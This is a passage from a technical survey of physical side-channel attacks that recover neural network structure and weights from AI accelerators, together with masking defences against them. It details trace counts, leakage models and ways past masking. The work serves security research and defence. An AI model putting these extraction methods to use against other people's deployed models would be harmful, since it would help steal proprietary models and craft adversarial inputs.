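Xilinx, now part of AMD, supplies an accelerator called the DPU (deep learning processing unit), which customers load onto FPGAs. Its design is encrypted, so customers can use the circuit but can't inspect it. Gongye and co-workers (2024) attacked it using electromagnetic measurements. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gongye's team worked out how the DPU divides up inputs and which operations it runs in parallel. Encrypting the design does not hide this, because the circuit has to perform the same operations whether or not its design is encrypted.

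In their survey of earlier work, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (*TPUXtract*, 2025) report that the attack also recovered the weights of the first two layers of a convolutional network but missed several of the network's settings, such as the step size of its convolutions. To simplify the weight attack, Gongye and co-workers solved linear equations to find network inputs that would set selected inputs of a deeper layer to zero. Their result is therefore weaker evidence that the attack works on layers where an attacker can't find such inputs.

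Researchers have had less success with the Intel Neural Compute Stick, a USB accelerator. Won and co-workers used electromagnetic measurements and recovered only a few weights of a network whose weights were each either 1 or −1. They also assumed the attacker already knew the network's structure.

*Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes a copy of GoogLeNet v1 made using simulated traces rather than measurements from a device. OpenVINO is Intel's software for running networks on many kinds of processor. The network is an image classifier with 6.8 million parameters and 8-bit weights, and the copy was almost as accurate as the original. The researchers chose realistic settings for the simulation by running preliminary tests on several boards, which they do not name.

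In the simulation, each bit of a product v contributes its own amount to the signal:

L(v) = Σ αₛvₛ + ε

vₛ is bit number s, αₛ is its contribution, and ε is random noise. If every αₛ is 1, this becomes the Hamming weight model plus noise. The table shows how the attack depended on the variation between bits and on whether the attacker knew the αₛ. The original network classified 62.36% of the images correctly.

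| Variance of αₛ | Attacker's leakage model | Weights correct in separate test | Accuracy of copied network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 61.36% |
| 1 | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 0.10% |
| 1 | Correct αₛ | 46.7% | 59.29% |

The copy can work well even when many weights are slightly wrong, but an unsuitable leakage model makes it useless. Jap and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. Their simulation is very favourable to the attacker in other ways. The noise variance was only 0.5, while a single bit contributes about 1, and no other neurons contributed to the signal. Each simulated attack had 100,000 traces in which the product appeared by itself. The study shows how errors in the leakage model affect a large network, but not that anyone can obtain such traces from a commercial accelerator.

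### Why the structure is easier to recover

The length and rhythm of the chip's activity while it runs a layer depend on the layer's size and type. Because a layer runs for many clock cycles, these differences add up and can be visible in a few traces or even one. A single neuron's value affects the signal for about one cycle, while many other operations contribute at the same time. An attacker can therefore recognise a layer with 512 neurons without being able to recover their individual outputs.

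In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay attacked NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has made public and also builds into some Jetson boards. They put its smallest version on a research FPGA board, with Linux running in the background, and trained neural networks to recognise features of a layer from power traces and timing. For LeNet, a small image classifier, they recovered the number and types of layers and settings such as kernel sizes with more than 95% accuracy.

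Gupta and colleagues did not try to recover weights, which would probably be much harder because of NVDLA's design. NVDLA sends the same input to eight multiplier units at once, each working for a different neuron or kernel. CPA failed with eight such units on Brosch and colleagues' FPGA.

A trained classifier can recognise only settings like those in its training data. Because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it, that data would have to cover combinations of layers. If each layer had 1,000 possible settings, three layers would have a billion combinations, far too many to record in advance. Kurian and colleagues avoid this by identifying one layer at a time. They run candidates for the first layer on the device, compare each trace with the matching part of the target's trace, and keep the best match. They then add candidates for the second layer. Identifying three layers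 this way would require 3,000 comparisons.

They attacked a commercial Edge TPU, Google's accelerator for small devices, on a development board. They recovered the layer settings of networks such as ResNet-50 and Inception V3 with 99.91% accuracy, including networks with branches that split and rejoin. The attacker has to run their own networks on the same device and know which software prepares networks for it, but doesn't need the target network's output. Recovering so many layers from an unmodified commercial chip is a strong result, but the attack recovers no weights, so a copy of the network still has to be trained.

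Memory traffic can also reveal a network's structure. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, whose simulations and small FPGA test appeared earlier, exploits the data that processing elements pass to their neighbours. Suppose four elements compute four neighbouring outputs of a convolution that moves one pixel at a time. In the first cycle, they read pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the next, they need pixels 2, 3, 4 and 5, but only pixel 5 has to come from the shared buffer. If the convolution moved two pixels at a time, they would need pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and then 2, 4, 6 and 8, which requires four new reads. An observer can therefore distinguish the two settings by counting reads. An older attack that observed only traffic with the main memory left 24 possible structures for AlexNet.

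Weight attacks depend on knowing the network's structure, because CPA can't predict a partial sum without it. In their 2024 survey, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues found that every physical attack on weights either assumed a known structure or extracted it first.

The attacker also needs to know the hardware's settings. Lomet and colleagues recovered two of them, the number of bits per value and the degree of parallelism, from accelerators built with FINN, a program that gives each layer of a network its own circuit. Their research board could have one of eight configurations, which combined 4-bit or 6-bit numbers with four degrees of parallelism. The signal repeats more rapidly when more elements work in parallel, and a trained classifier recognised both settings from a single trace with more than 95% accuracy. Averaging four traces removed the remaining errors. Choosing among eight configurations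 is much easier than identifying an unknown design.

### Sensing voltage from elsewhere on the same chip

Lomet and colleagues placed a sensor on the same FPGA as the accelerator instead of using an external probe. Another customer might do the same if a cloud provider let several customers share one chip. Each customer would have a separate region, but all the regions would draw power from the same supply network. When one circuit draws more current, the voltage drops slightly across the chip, and signals in the other regions travel more slowly.

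A sensor called a time-to-digital converter measures this delay by sending a clock pulse through a long chain of identical small circuits and counting how many the pulse passes in a fixed time. If the pulse normally passes 100 and the voltage drop slows it by about 2%, the count falls to 98. A series of these counts forms a trace, so the attacker needs no equipment near the chip.

Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues (2022), in *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, used such a sensor to recover weights. They tested it on a research board with a Kintex-7 FPGA, not on a cloud provider's machine. They targeted a unit for a binarized network, in which each weight is either 1 or −1. For each pixel of the input image, the unit adds the pixel's value to the partial sum if the weight is 1 and subtracts it if the weight is −1. A pixel value of 5 changes an 8-bit register from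 0 to 5, which flips two bits, or from 0 to −5, which flips seven.

The attacker knew the input images and the network's structure. The experiment targeted the first three weights together, which left 2³ = 8 candidates. The correct candidate stood out with 99.99% confidence after 25,000 sensor traces, compared with 400 traces for an oscilloscope connected to the board's power supply. Recovering all the weights of a neuron with 784 inputs, three at a time, would take about 2,100 predictions.

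The signal from one unit was too weak, so Dubey and colleagues put 256 copies of it on the chip. All the copies processed the same data with the same weights, so their signals reinforced one another. In a real parallel accelerator, the units have different weights, and their signals mix. Dubey and colleagues expect the attack to work with fewer copies if the attacker collects more traces. With only one unit, the signal would be 256 times weaker and its variance about 65,000 times smaller. If the noise stayed the same, the attack would need about 1.6 billion traces.

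The researchers also started the target and the sensor at the same moment. A real customer normally can't control when another customer's circuit starts and would have to find the right moment from patterns in the trace. The experiment shows that an on-chip sensor can detect partial sums well enough for CPA, but only with a greatly amplified signal.

### Access, prior knowledge and layers recovered

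The table compares the measured attacks. Jap and colleagues are not included because they simulated their traces.

| Attack | Target | Access | What the attacker knew or controlled | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano, commercial | Probe beside the opened device | Structure, inputs, identical board | Weights in two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, commercial | Probe beside the opened device | Structure, chosen inputs, identical board | Weights in one layer |
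| *Kraken*, near the chip | Jetson Orin Nano, commercial | Probe beside the chip | Structure, chosen inputs | All 288 weights in one layer |
| *Kraken*, at 100 cm | RTX 4090, commercial | Antenna behind glass | Structure, inputs, seven neighbouring weights | One of three targeted weights |
| Gongye and co-workers | Xilinx DPU, commercial design on an FPGA | Electromagnetic measurements | Inputs | Structure, and weights in two layers |
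| Dubey and colleagues | Binarized network unit on a research board | Sensor on the same chip | Structure, inputs | Three binary weights |
| Gupta and colleagues | NVDLA on a research board | Power measurements | Similar networks for training the classifier | Structure of LeNet |
| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU, commercial | Probe beside the chip | Software, own networks on the same device | Structure of deep networks |
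| Lomet and colleagues | FINN accelerator on a research board | Sensor on the same chip | Possible hardware settings | Parallelism and number format |

The attacks that recovered whole layers of weights all used measurements taken close to the chip. Attacks that used an antenna or an on-chip sensor recovered only a few weights, and also needed things like known neighbouring weights or 256 copies of the target. Poorer access hinders recovery of the network's structure less, as Lomet and colleagues showed with an on-chip sensor.

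The owner of an edge device has physical access and can usually choose the inputs, but is limited mainly by the number of layers. Structure attacks have covered networks with dozens of layers, but none of these measurements recovered weights beyond the second layer. The cold-boot attack described earlier recovered a working network by reading it directly from the memory of a commercial accelerator system.

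## How depth and number format limit weight recovery

Noise is an obvious reason the measured attacks stopped at the second layer, so Qaiss and colleagues simulated an observer without noise, who receives the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of each partial sum for every input. The main target was a classifier trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It has six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights, and it calculates in 16-bit floating point, a common format on GPUs.

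The simulated attack applies CPA to one weight at a time, testing every 16-bit value between about −5 and 5. It doesn't try to recover the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales and shifts a layer's values, so a real attacker would have more to recover.

The attack on the classifier still got some weights wrong after 150,000 traces, while a similar noise-free attack on AES needs fewer than ten to recover the whole key. AES passes its data through a table that gives very different outputs for similar inputs. For example, the table replaces 0 with 99 and 1 with 124, which differ in five of their eight bits. A key guess that is wrong by one bit therefore predicts quite different signals from the correct key. A weighted sum has no such table, so two nearly equal weights give nearly equal products.

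### Neighbouring weights with the same partial sum

Without noise, the correct weight has a correlation of exactly 1 if the earlier weights are right. CPA can then fail only if a wrong candidate fits every trace equally well, which is common because of rounding.

A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. In a simple format with three binary digits after the point, numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, while numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.5 apart. Suppose the input is 1 and the observer has to decide between the neighbouring weights 1 and 1.125:

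| Partial sum so far | New sum with weight 1 | New sum with weight 1.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.125, stored as 5 |

The two weights produce different sums from a starting value of 0.5, but from a starting value of 4 both leave 5 in the register, so no measurement of the register can distinguish them. Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision.

Multiplication can cause collisions too. With an input of 1.25, the chip stores the products for weights 1 and 1.125 as 1.25 and 1.375. The weights 1.75 and 1.875 give 2.1875 and 2.34375, but stored numbers above 2 are 0.25 apart, so both become 2.25. In the classifier, a weight and its neighbour gave the same stored product for about 25% of inputs on average.

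These are the only collisions for the first weight of a sum, because the register starts at zero. The collision rate is about 50% for the second weight and approaches 100% for weights late in a long sum. The partial sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products, which widens the gaps between the numbers the register can store. This affects fully connected layers most. Each neuron in the classifier's first fully connected layer adds 2,048 products, compared with at most 1,152 in a convolutional layer.

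A large partial sum can also absorb a small product completely. If a 16-bit floating-point sum is between 8 and 16, adding a product smaller than 0.0039 doesn't change it. If the inputs are around 1, every weight smaller than this looks like zero.

More traces help only if the candidates sometimes produce different signals. If two neighbouring candidates differ in an average of one trace in 10,000, an observer with 10,000 traces has a 37% chance of seeing no difference. In the simulation, the attack needed fewer traces with the Hamming distance than with the Hamming weight because the Hamming distance produced fewer collisions.

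Some GPUs round less often than this analysis assumes. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues attacked a fused multiply-add instruction, which rounds only once, after the addition. This should remove some collisions caused by multiplication, but rounding large sums would still hide small differences.

### Reversed signs and wrong exponents

A wrong candidate can also produce a different partial sum with the same predicted signal. If all inputs to a neuron are positive, reversing the signs of all its weights changes only the sign bit of each partial sum. The predicted Hamming weight differs by a constant 1, which doesn't affect the correlation. The Hamming distance doesn't change, because the sign bit flips in both the old and the new sum.

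Inputs of zero break this symmetry very slightly for the Hamming weight, because the sign of a weight has no effect on a product of zero. Even after Qaiss and colleagues added thousands of zeros, the two predictions had a correlation above 0.998, so a little noise would make them indistinguishable.

In the eight-layer classifier, only the last layer has this problem, because batch normalisation gives the other layers inputs of both signs. Because of a reversed sign there, the copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces kept misclassifying images of the affected class. An attacker with a few labelled images can find such a class and reverse the signs of its weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two larger image classifiers, apply batch normalisation before ReLU, so the inputs to their deeper layers are never negative. For these networks, the attack tries both signs and keeps the one that gives higher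 correlations in the next layer.

The first weight of a sum is also easy to confuse with its double or half. For the strongest competing candidates of this kind, Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of ones differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98% of cases. In the first fully connected layer, the difference was almost constant, at exactly 1 in 92% of cases. Without noise, the exceptions are enough to identify the correct exponent, but noise makes them easy to miss.

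A profiled attack should have less trouble with constant differences, because it compares the signal with a known average for each number of ones. This may be why *Guess My Weight* could separate a weight from its halves and quarters with at most a few hundred noisy traces.

### Deep layers receive less varied inputs

An image classifier reduces thousands of different pictures to a few labels by discarding most of their differences, so neurons in deeper layers may receive fewer distinct values. CPA needs this variation because it identifies a weight by how the signal changes with the input.

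The attack could recover weights much deeper in the trained classifier than in the same classifier with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues tested two kinds of random weights and simulated 10,000 traces for each. With weights drawn evenly between −5 and 5, as in the measurements by Horvath and colleagues, the numbers became too large for the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a widely used program for training networks, the outputs shrank towards zero. In both cases, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on.

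Images with random pixel values led to more errors than natural images in nearly every layer, and the gap widened with depth. Natural images that the classifier usually misclassified were less useful in the deeper layers. A camera's owner could easily supply natural images, so these results correct earlier experiments more than they hinder an attacker.

Horvath and colleagues had expected that deeper layers would not require more traces, because their attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. The simulation suggests that deeper layers do require more. Three of the researchers worked on both papers.

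If an input is zero in every trace, for instance because a ReLU neuron in the previous layer never becomes active, the weight on that input never changes the partial sum and so leaves no signal. In a convolutional layer, a weight's input may vary more at some image positions than at others. For each weight, the attack by Qaiss and colleagues therefore uses the position with the largest number of distinct input values.

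Each weight in a fully connected layer has only one input, so the attack cannot choose a different one. In VGG-11, the attack recovered few exact weights in the second-to-last layer, which is fully connected, yet the copy was as accurate as the original. An unrecoverable weight does no harm as long as its input stays at zero, but if an unusual image makes the input positive, the copy's output may be badly wrong. When candidate values tie, the simulated attack picks the largest, which can set such a weight near 5, so picking zero would be safer.

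### How many traces a whole network takes

A functional copy of the eight-layer classifier took 5,000 traces with the Hamming distance and 20,000 with the Hamming weight. The results for all three networks, using the Hamming distance, are:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of original | Traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
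| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

For VGG-11, Qaiss and colleagues first compared two versions of the attack with 40,000 traces each. The version that always used the same position in the image failed, while the one that chose the best position for each weight recovered a network as accurate as the original. The second version needs only half of those traces.

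With ResNet-18, the attack failed in the second-to-last layer, even with 200,000 traces. The calculation took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, so depth seems to matter much more than size.

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Their evidence is weak, because it comes from three networks with different designs, one of which they could not copy. Within VGG-11, the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling from the second layer on, the eleventh would have needed about 256,000, but 20,000 were enough for the whole network. The number clearly rises with depth, but these results don't establish how fast it would rise in a network with a hundred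 layers.

### Why small errors often disappear

Joud and colleagues describe a snowball effect, in which one wrong weight causes errors in later ones. Qaiss and colleagues found that small errors usually disappear. They changed one weight in a convolutional layer to the next number the 16-bit format can represent and compared the partial sums with the original ones. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the sums matched the originals.

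The rounding that hides a weight from the observer also removes the error from mistaking its value. In the three-digit format, mistaking a weight of 1 for 1.125 turned a sum of 1.5 into 1.625. If the next product is 4, the exact sums are 5.5 and 5.625, but the chip stores both as 5.5.

Other parts of the network remove errors too. If a pre-activation should be −1 and the copy calculates −1.2, ReLU turns both into 0. In the simulation, ReLU and batch normalisation reduced the share of wrong values, while convolutional and pooling layers increased it. Each output of these layers depends on several inputs, so an error in any of them can affect it.

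Both accounts can be right, because they concern errors of different sizes. An error in a weight's last digit tends to vanish, but a reversed sign or a halved weight does not. When the copy of a layer contains a neuron with the wrong sign, the correlations for the weights that use its output fall noticeably, and the attack uses this drop to correct signs. Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that a halved first weight led to roughly halved later weights in their systolic array.

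This also limits what an attacker can gain by going back to correct earlier choices. The attacker can detect a wrong early weight only if it makes the later ones fit worse. Small errors don't have this effect, so the attacker can't find them this way, although they also do little damage.

### Recovery with realistic noise

Even a little noise greatly increases the number of traces the attack needs. Qaiss and colleagues measured the noise in the same unit as the signal, so a standard deviation of 4 is as large as the effect of four changing bits. At this level, a functional copy of the eight-layer classifier took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. It took about 400,000 at a standard deviation of 8, and 800,000 were not enough at 16. Going from 4 to 8 only doubled the number of traces, although Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. These results are for the version with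 a fixed position, and choosing the best position improved them.

To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues reproduced the setting of BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues' attack on Jetson boards. Horvath and colleagues had not published their noise level, so Qaiss and colleagues simulated EfficientNet with random weights and 12.24 million traces, and adjusted the noise until the success rate roughly matched the measured one. A standard deviation of 850 fit best. They then repeated the attack on a trained EfficientNet with natural images.

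| | Random weights and inputs, earlier weights given | Trained weights, natural images, earlier weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, 864 weights | 85.76% | 33.9% |
| Second layer, 288 weights | 76.39% | 1.74% |

In the second layer of the trained network, the attack found five weights, or 1.74%. A noise level of 850 also explains why neighbouring candidates are hard to separate. If the number of flipped bits varies as much as it would for 16 random bits, its variance is 4 and the correct weight has a correlation of only about 0.0024. A candidate whose predictions have a correlation of 0.95 with the correct ones would score only about 0.0001 lower. With 12 million traces, random variation in the difference is nearly as large.

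The drop from 85.76% to 33.9% doesn't measure how much harder trained weights are to recover, because the second experiment also used different inputs and let errors in earlier weights affect later ones. Weights spread evenly between −5 and 5 probably help the attacker, since only 2% of them lie within 0.1 of zero, where trained weights are often concentrated. Without noise, however, the deep layers were much easier to attack in the trained network than in the one with random weights, so testing on random weights can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be on a trained network.

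The noise level is an indirect estimate from one experiment, and a better probe position could lower it. The percentages count a weight as wrong even if only its last digit is wrong. Still, Qaiss and colleagues expect the complete attack to fail at noise levels well below their estimate. The result for their own classifier was similar, with 38.3% of the first layer's weights correct.

### What partial recovery is worth

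When weight recovery fails partway through a network, the attacker can usually tell at which layer. The best candidate's correlation is clearly higher than the others' in the recovered layers, but this lead shrinks sharply in the layer where recovery fails. The attacker can then keep the earlier layers and train the rest.

Qaiss and colleagues tested this with up to 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10. For all three networks, copies with more layers recovered by the attack needed fewer images to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. This helps an attacker who can collect some labelled data but much less than the network's owner had.

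Recovering more layers also made adversarial inputs more effective, and a complete functional copy worked as well as an exact one for making them. Qaiss and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 5 on a scale of 255. Within that limit, inputs made on the copy recovered from 5,000 traces succeeded about as often as inputs made on the original.

These benefits depend on recovering several layers accurately, which the simulation with realistic noise did not achieve. Recovering only the first layer would be especially unhelpful for image classifiers. Their first layers often detect general features such as edges, so a free public network may provide a good substitute.

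### Does it matter which weights the network has?

Brosch and colleagues say the weight distribution doesn't affect CPA's success. In simulations, evenly and normally distributed weights gave almost the same correlations, and weights from a trained layer made little difference on their FPGA.

Most of the disagreement with Qaiss and colleagues comes from the different settings. Brosch and colleagues studied a single integer layer. Integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so no product is lost to rounding, and neighbouring weights always give different sums unless the input is zero. The inputs were random numbers, so they did not lose variety as the inputs to deep layers do. They also examined at most the first eight additions of a sum, whereas the worst collisions in the floating-point classifier occur hundreds of additions later. They mainly asked how many parallel neurons an attack can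 tolerate, and the distribution may indeed make little difference to that.

Their more general claim, that CPA is independent of the values, is too broad even for integers. The attack by Yoshida and colleagues confused one neuron's weights with a quarter of their values, which was possible only because all of them were divisible by 4. Recovery also depends on the inputs. The corners of the handwritten digit images are black, so an attacker who used only such images would never observe the corner pixels' weights in use. Random inputs solve this in the first layer, where the attacker controls them directly, but not in deeper layers.

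### Floating-point, integer and binary weights

The number format determines how many candidates an attacker has to test and which of them are easy to confuse.

| Format | Candidates for one weight | Candidates if several products enter the sum together | Typical confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 4.3 billion | – | Neighbours, reversed signs, doubles and halves |
| 16-bit floating point | 35,330 between −5 and 5 | – | Neighbours, reversed signs, doubles and halves |
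| 8-bit integer | 256 | 4.3 billion for four weights | Doubles and halves |
| Binary | 2 | 4.3 billion for 32 weights | Sets of weights with the same sum |

Neighbouring weights should collide about as often in a 32-bit format as in a 16-bit one, because the gaps between weights and the gaps between the sums that a register can hold are both much smaller. Confusing two neighbours causes a smaller error in the 32-bit format, however, since they differ by roughly one part in ten million. A sum also has to be far larger than a product before adding the product leaves it unchanged. *Guess My Weight* recovered a 32-bit weight exactly, but this was the first weight of a neuron, for which addition causes no collisions.

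Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer networks but suggest they may be easier to attack. Exact sums avoid the collisions caused by rounding, and each weight has only 256 candidates instead of 35,330. Signs should also be easier to recover. In 8-bit two's complement, the products 1, 2 and 3 have 1, 1 and 2 bits set, while −1, −2 and −3 have 8, 7 and 7. The difference isn't constant, so the correlation can distinguish the two signs.

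Integers would not solve the problems that come from depth. Inputs can still be zero in every trace, and an 8-bit neuron output can take only 256 values, which may reduce variety further. If a weight is wrong by 1 and its input is non-zero, every later partial sum in that neuron is wrong too, because no rounding removes the error before the neuron's calculation ends. Jap and colleagues' copied GoogLeNet tolerated many slightly wrong weights, but their simulation didn't test recovery through partial sums.

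*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) describes binary networks that restrict both weights and neuron outputs to 1 and −1, so the hardware can store each one as a single bit, with 0 representing −1. The hardware then replaces multiplication with XNOR, which gives 1 when two bits are equal, and counts the ones. For the weights (1, −1, 1) and the inputs (1, 1, −1), the XNOR of 101 and 110 is 100. One bit is 1 and two are 0, so the weighted sum is 1 − 2 = −1.

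*MaskedNet* (2019) compares hardware for binarized neural networks to hardware for block ciphers such as AES. Both work on single bits and need no floating-point rounding. But a binary neuron sums its products, and changing one weight changes that sum by only 2, whereas a small change in a cipher's key affects many bits.

Binary weights are easy to recover on sequential hardware. Maji and colleagues exactly recovered a two-layer binary network for handwritten digits by timing its software, which took longer to subtract an input for a weight of −1 than to add it for a weight of 1. Parallel hardware may add many products before it stores a sum. If it adds 32 products of binary weights at a time, the attacker faces 2³² combinations, the same number as for four 8-bit weights. For 8-bit weights, the attacker can reduce this number by finding traces in which the inputs to the weights not being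 targeted are zero. This isn't possible in the deeper layers of a fully binary network, where every input is 1 or −1. But every weight in those layers affects the sum in every trace, so none is hidden by an input that is always zero.

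## Masking and shuffling the computation

Researchers have used binary networks to test defences that randomise the computation. Masking splits every value into random shares, so an observer using correlation power analysis (CPA) can no longer predict what a register holds. Shuffling and random delays leave the values unchanged but vary when the chip calculates each one.

### Splitting neuron A's partial sum

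Suppose neuron A receives the input (2, 2) again, but the chip now calculates modulo 256, so results wrap around and −4 becomes 252. For the first input, the chip draws a random share, 150, and calculates the other share as 2 − 150 = −148, which is 108 modulo 256. For the second input, it draws 37. It then carries out the weighted sum on each share separately:

| Step | Share 1 | Share 2 | Total modulo 256 |
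|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 150 | 108 | 2 |
| Multiply by 3 | 194 | 68 | 6 |
| Second input | 37 | 221 | 2 |
| Multiply by −2 | 182 | 70 | 252 (−4) |
| Add the two products | 120 | 138 | 2 |
| Add the bias to share 1 | 121 | 138 | 3 |

The totals are always correct because, for a random share r,

w(x − r) + wr = wx

Each share of an input is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the input is. The chip draws new random numbers for every inference, so the signal from one share isn't correlated with the known inputs. A linear step such as addition needs only a second adder, or a second pass through the same one.

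Some weights still leave a pattern in the masked products. A weight of −2 makes both products even, so their lowest bit is always 0, and a weight of 0 would make both products 0. CPA can't use these patterns because they are the same for every input, but an attacker who has measured an identical device might recognise them. Binary networks avoid the problem because multiplying a uniformly random share by 1 or −1 leaves it uniformly random.

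ReLU is much harder to mask. Neither 121 nor 138 shows whether the total is positive, and adding them would put the unmasked pre-activation in the circuit. The chip has to work out the sign from the carries between bits without ever forming the total. Boolean masking suits such bit-by-bit steps. It splits a bit a into shares a₀ and a₁ with a = a₀ ⊕ a₁. XOR is linear, so the chip can apply it to each share separately, but AND produces mixed terms:

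a·b = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The chip has to add these terms without combining both shares of a or of b, which takes extra gates and a fresh random bit. Carries and comparisons contain many AND operations, so they need many extra gates and random bits.

Switching between the two kinds of share adds a further cost. For single-bit shares,

x₀ ⊕ x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 2x₀x₁

so the shares 1 and 1 mean 0 under XOR but 2 under addition. The correction contains the product of both shares, which the chip must not calculate openly. Cryptographic chips need this conversion too, and Hutter and Rezaei Shahmirzadi, in *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware*, describe dedicated circuits for it.

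### A sign bit that masking did not hide

*MaskedNet* presented the first neural network hardware with protection against power analysis. The network had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs, and ran on a research FPGA board. An adder tree calculated each neuron's sum and stored intermediate results after every stage. A second-stage register held the sum of four inputs, each multiplied by a binary weight, so there were 16 possible weight combinations. On the unprotected design, CPA needed roughly 40,000 traces to identify the four weights, although reversing all their signs also gave a high correlation.

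The protected version sent the two shares of each input through the tree one after the other. It used ordinary subtraction without wraparound, so x − r could be negative. With a random r between 0 and 255, this happens 21% of the time for a pixel value of 200 and 92% of the time for a pixel value of 20. A weight of −1 reverses the sign. An observer who knows the pixels can therefore find the weight from the sign bit, even though the other bits are masked.

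The design hid the sign by computing it together with its opposite and resetting both wires to 0 before each step, so one of the two wires rose every time, whichever sign was correct. This approach, called hiding, depends on both wires drawing the same current, but they never match perfectly. A statistical test could distinguish the two signs after about 40,000 traces.

An attack on the protected design succeeded after about 200 traces with the random numbers switched off, but the same type of attack still failed after 100,000 traces with them on. The 200 traces were apparently for an easier target than the weights in the adder tree, so this improvement of at least 500-fold may not apply to those weights. For them, 100,000 traces is only two and a half times the number needed to attack the unprotected design.

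The protection increased the time for one inference from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, mainly because the adder tree processes the shares one at a time. The protected design also needed 2.7 times as many lookup tables, the small configurable circuits that perform logic on an FPGA.

### Combining the shares again

A different attack on the masked activation function of *MaskedNet* needed only about 3,700 traces. It used the spread of the signal instead of its average. Suppose a chip handles both Boolean shares of a secret bit at the same moment:

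| Secret bit | Possible shares | Number of ones | Average | Average squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average signal is the same for both values of the bit, so ordinary CPA fails. The observer can distinguish the two values by subtracting the average from each measurement and squaring the result. When the chip handles the shares at different moments, the observer can instead multiply the deviations from the average at those two moments.

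A design is first-order secure if the average signal at any one moment is independent of the secret. Second-order security requires the same independence for every combination of two moments, and for squares such as those above. Protection of order d needs at least d + 1 shares. Adding a share considerably increases the computation needed for AND operations, since two shares of each input give four products and three shares give nine.

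Squaring also amplifies noise. If a low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) falls to a tenth of its value, a second-order attack needs about a hundred times as many traces, while ordinary CPA needs about ten times as many. Two shares therefore protect a noisy chip far better than a quiet one. The research board used for *MaskedNet* had very little noise, so the attack would probably need many more traces on a finished product.

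### Masking every gate

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, avoided the sign problem by using Boolean shares throughout. The activation function then costs almost nothing, because a binary neuron's output is the inverted sign bit and the chip only has to invert one of its shares. Addition becomes the expensive part. For input bits a and b and an incoming carry c, an adder calculates

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

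carry = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

so every bit position needs three masked AND gates.

These gates can fail in practice even if the equations are correct. Signals arrive at slightly different times, so a gate may briefly produce a wrong output, called a glitch. The masked AND gate starts with a random bit r and adds the four products to it one by one. If r arrives late, the circuit briefly calculates

a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b

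which reveals b whenever a₀ is 1. *BoMaNet* adds registers that hold the signals back until they can all enter the next gate together.

Those registers make the adder slow. A 20-bit addition takes 100 cycles, plus one to store the result, and the chip can't add a neuron's next product until the previous sum is ready. To avoid waiting each time, which would make the weighted sums about a hundred times slower, the chip works on 101 neurons in rotation, starting a new addition every cycle. This is why the hidden layers have 1,010 neurons, a multiple of 101.

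As a result, an inference takes only 3.5% longer than without masking, but the circuit is 5.9 times as large. The masked adder accounts for 12% of the additional lookup tables. About two thirds are used for the storage and control logic for the 101 unfinished sums.

Dubey and colleagues compare the two designs by multiplying area by the number of cycles. They find that *MaskedNet* does roughly a hundred times better, which they attribute to its partial protection adding less overhead. However, most of the difference comes from the unprotected designs, because one adds as many as 784 products in parallel and the other uses a single adder. Masking increases the product of area and time about 5.2-fold for *MaskedNet* and 6.1-fold for *BoMaNet*, each relative to its own baseline, so complete masking adds only slightly more overhead than partial masking.

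### Threshold implementations

Threshold implementations prevent glitches from combining the shares, whatever order the signals arrive in. They divide a calculation into parts and withhold at least one share of each secret from every part. With three shares, an AND can have the parts

c₀ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

c₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₀ ⊕ a₀b₂

c₂ = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀

The first part never receives a₀ or b₀, so no glitch inside it can reveal a or b. The other two parts each lack a different share of each input. Together, the three parts contain all nine products, so c₀ ⊕ c₁ ⊕ c₂ = ab.

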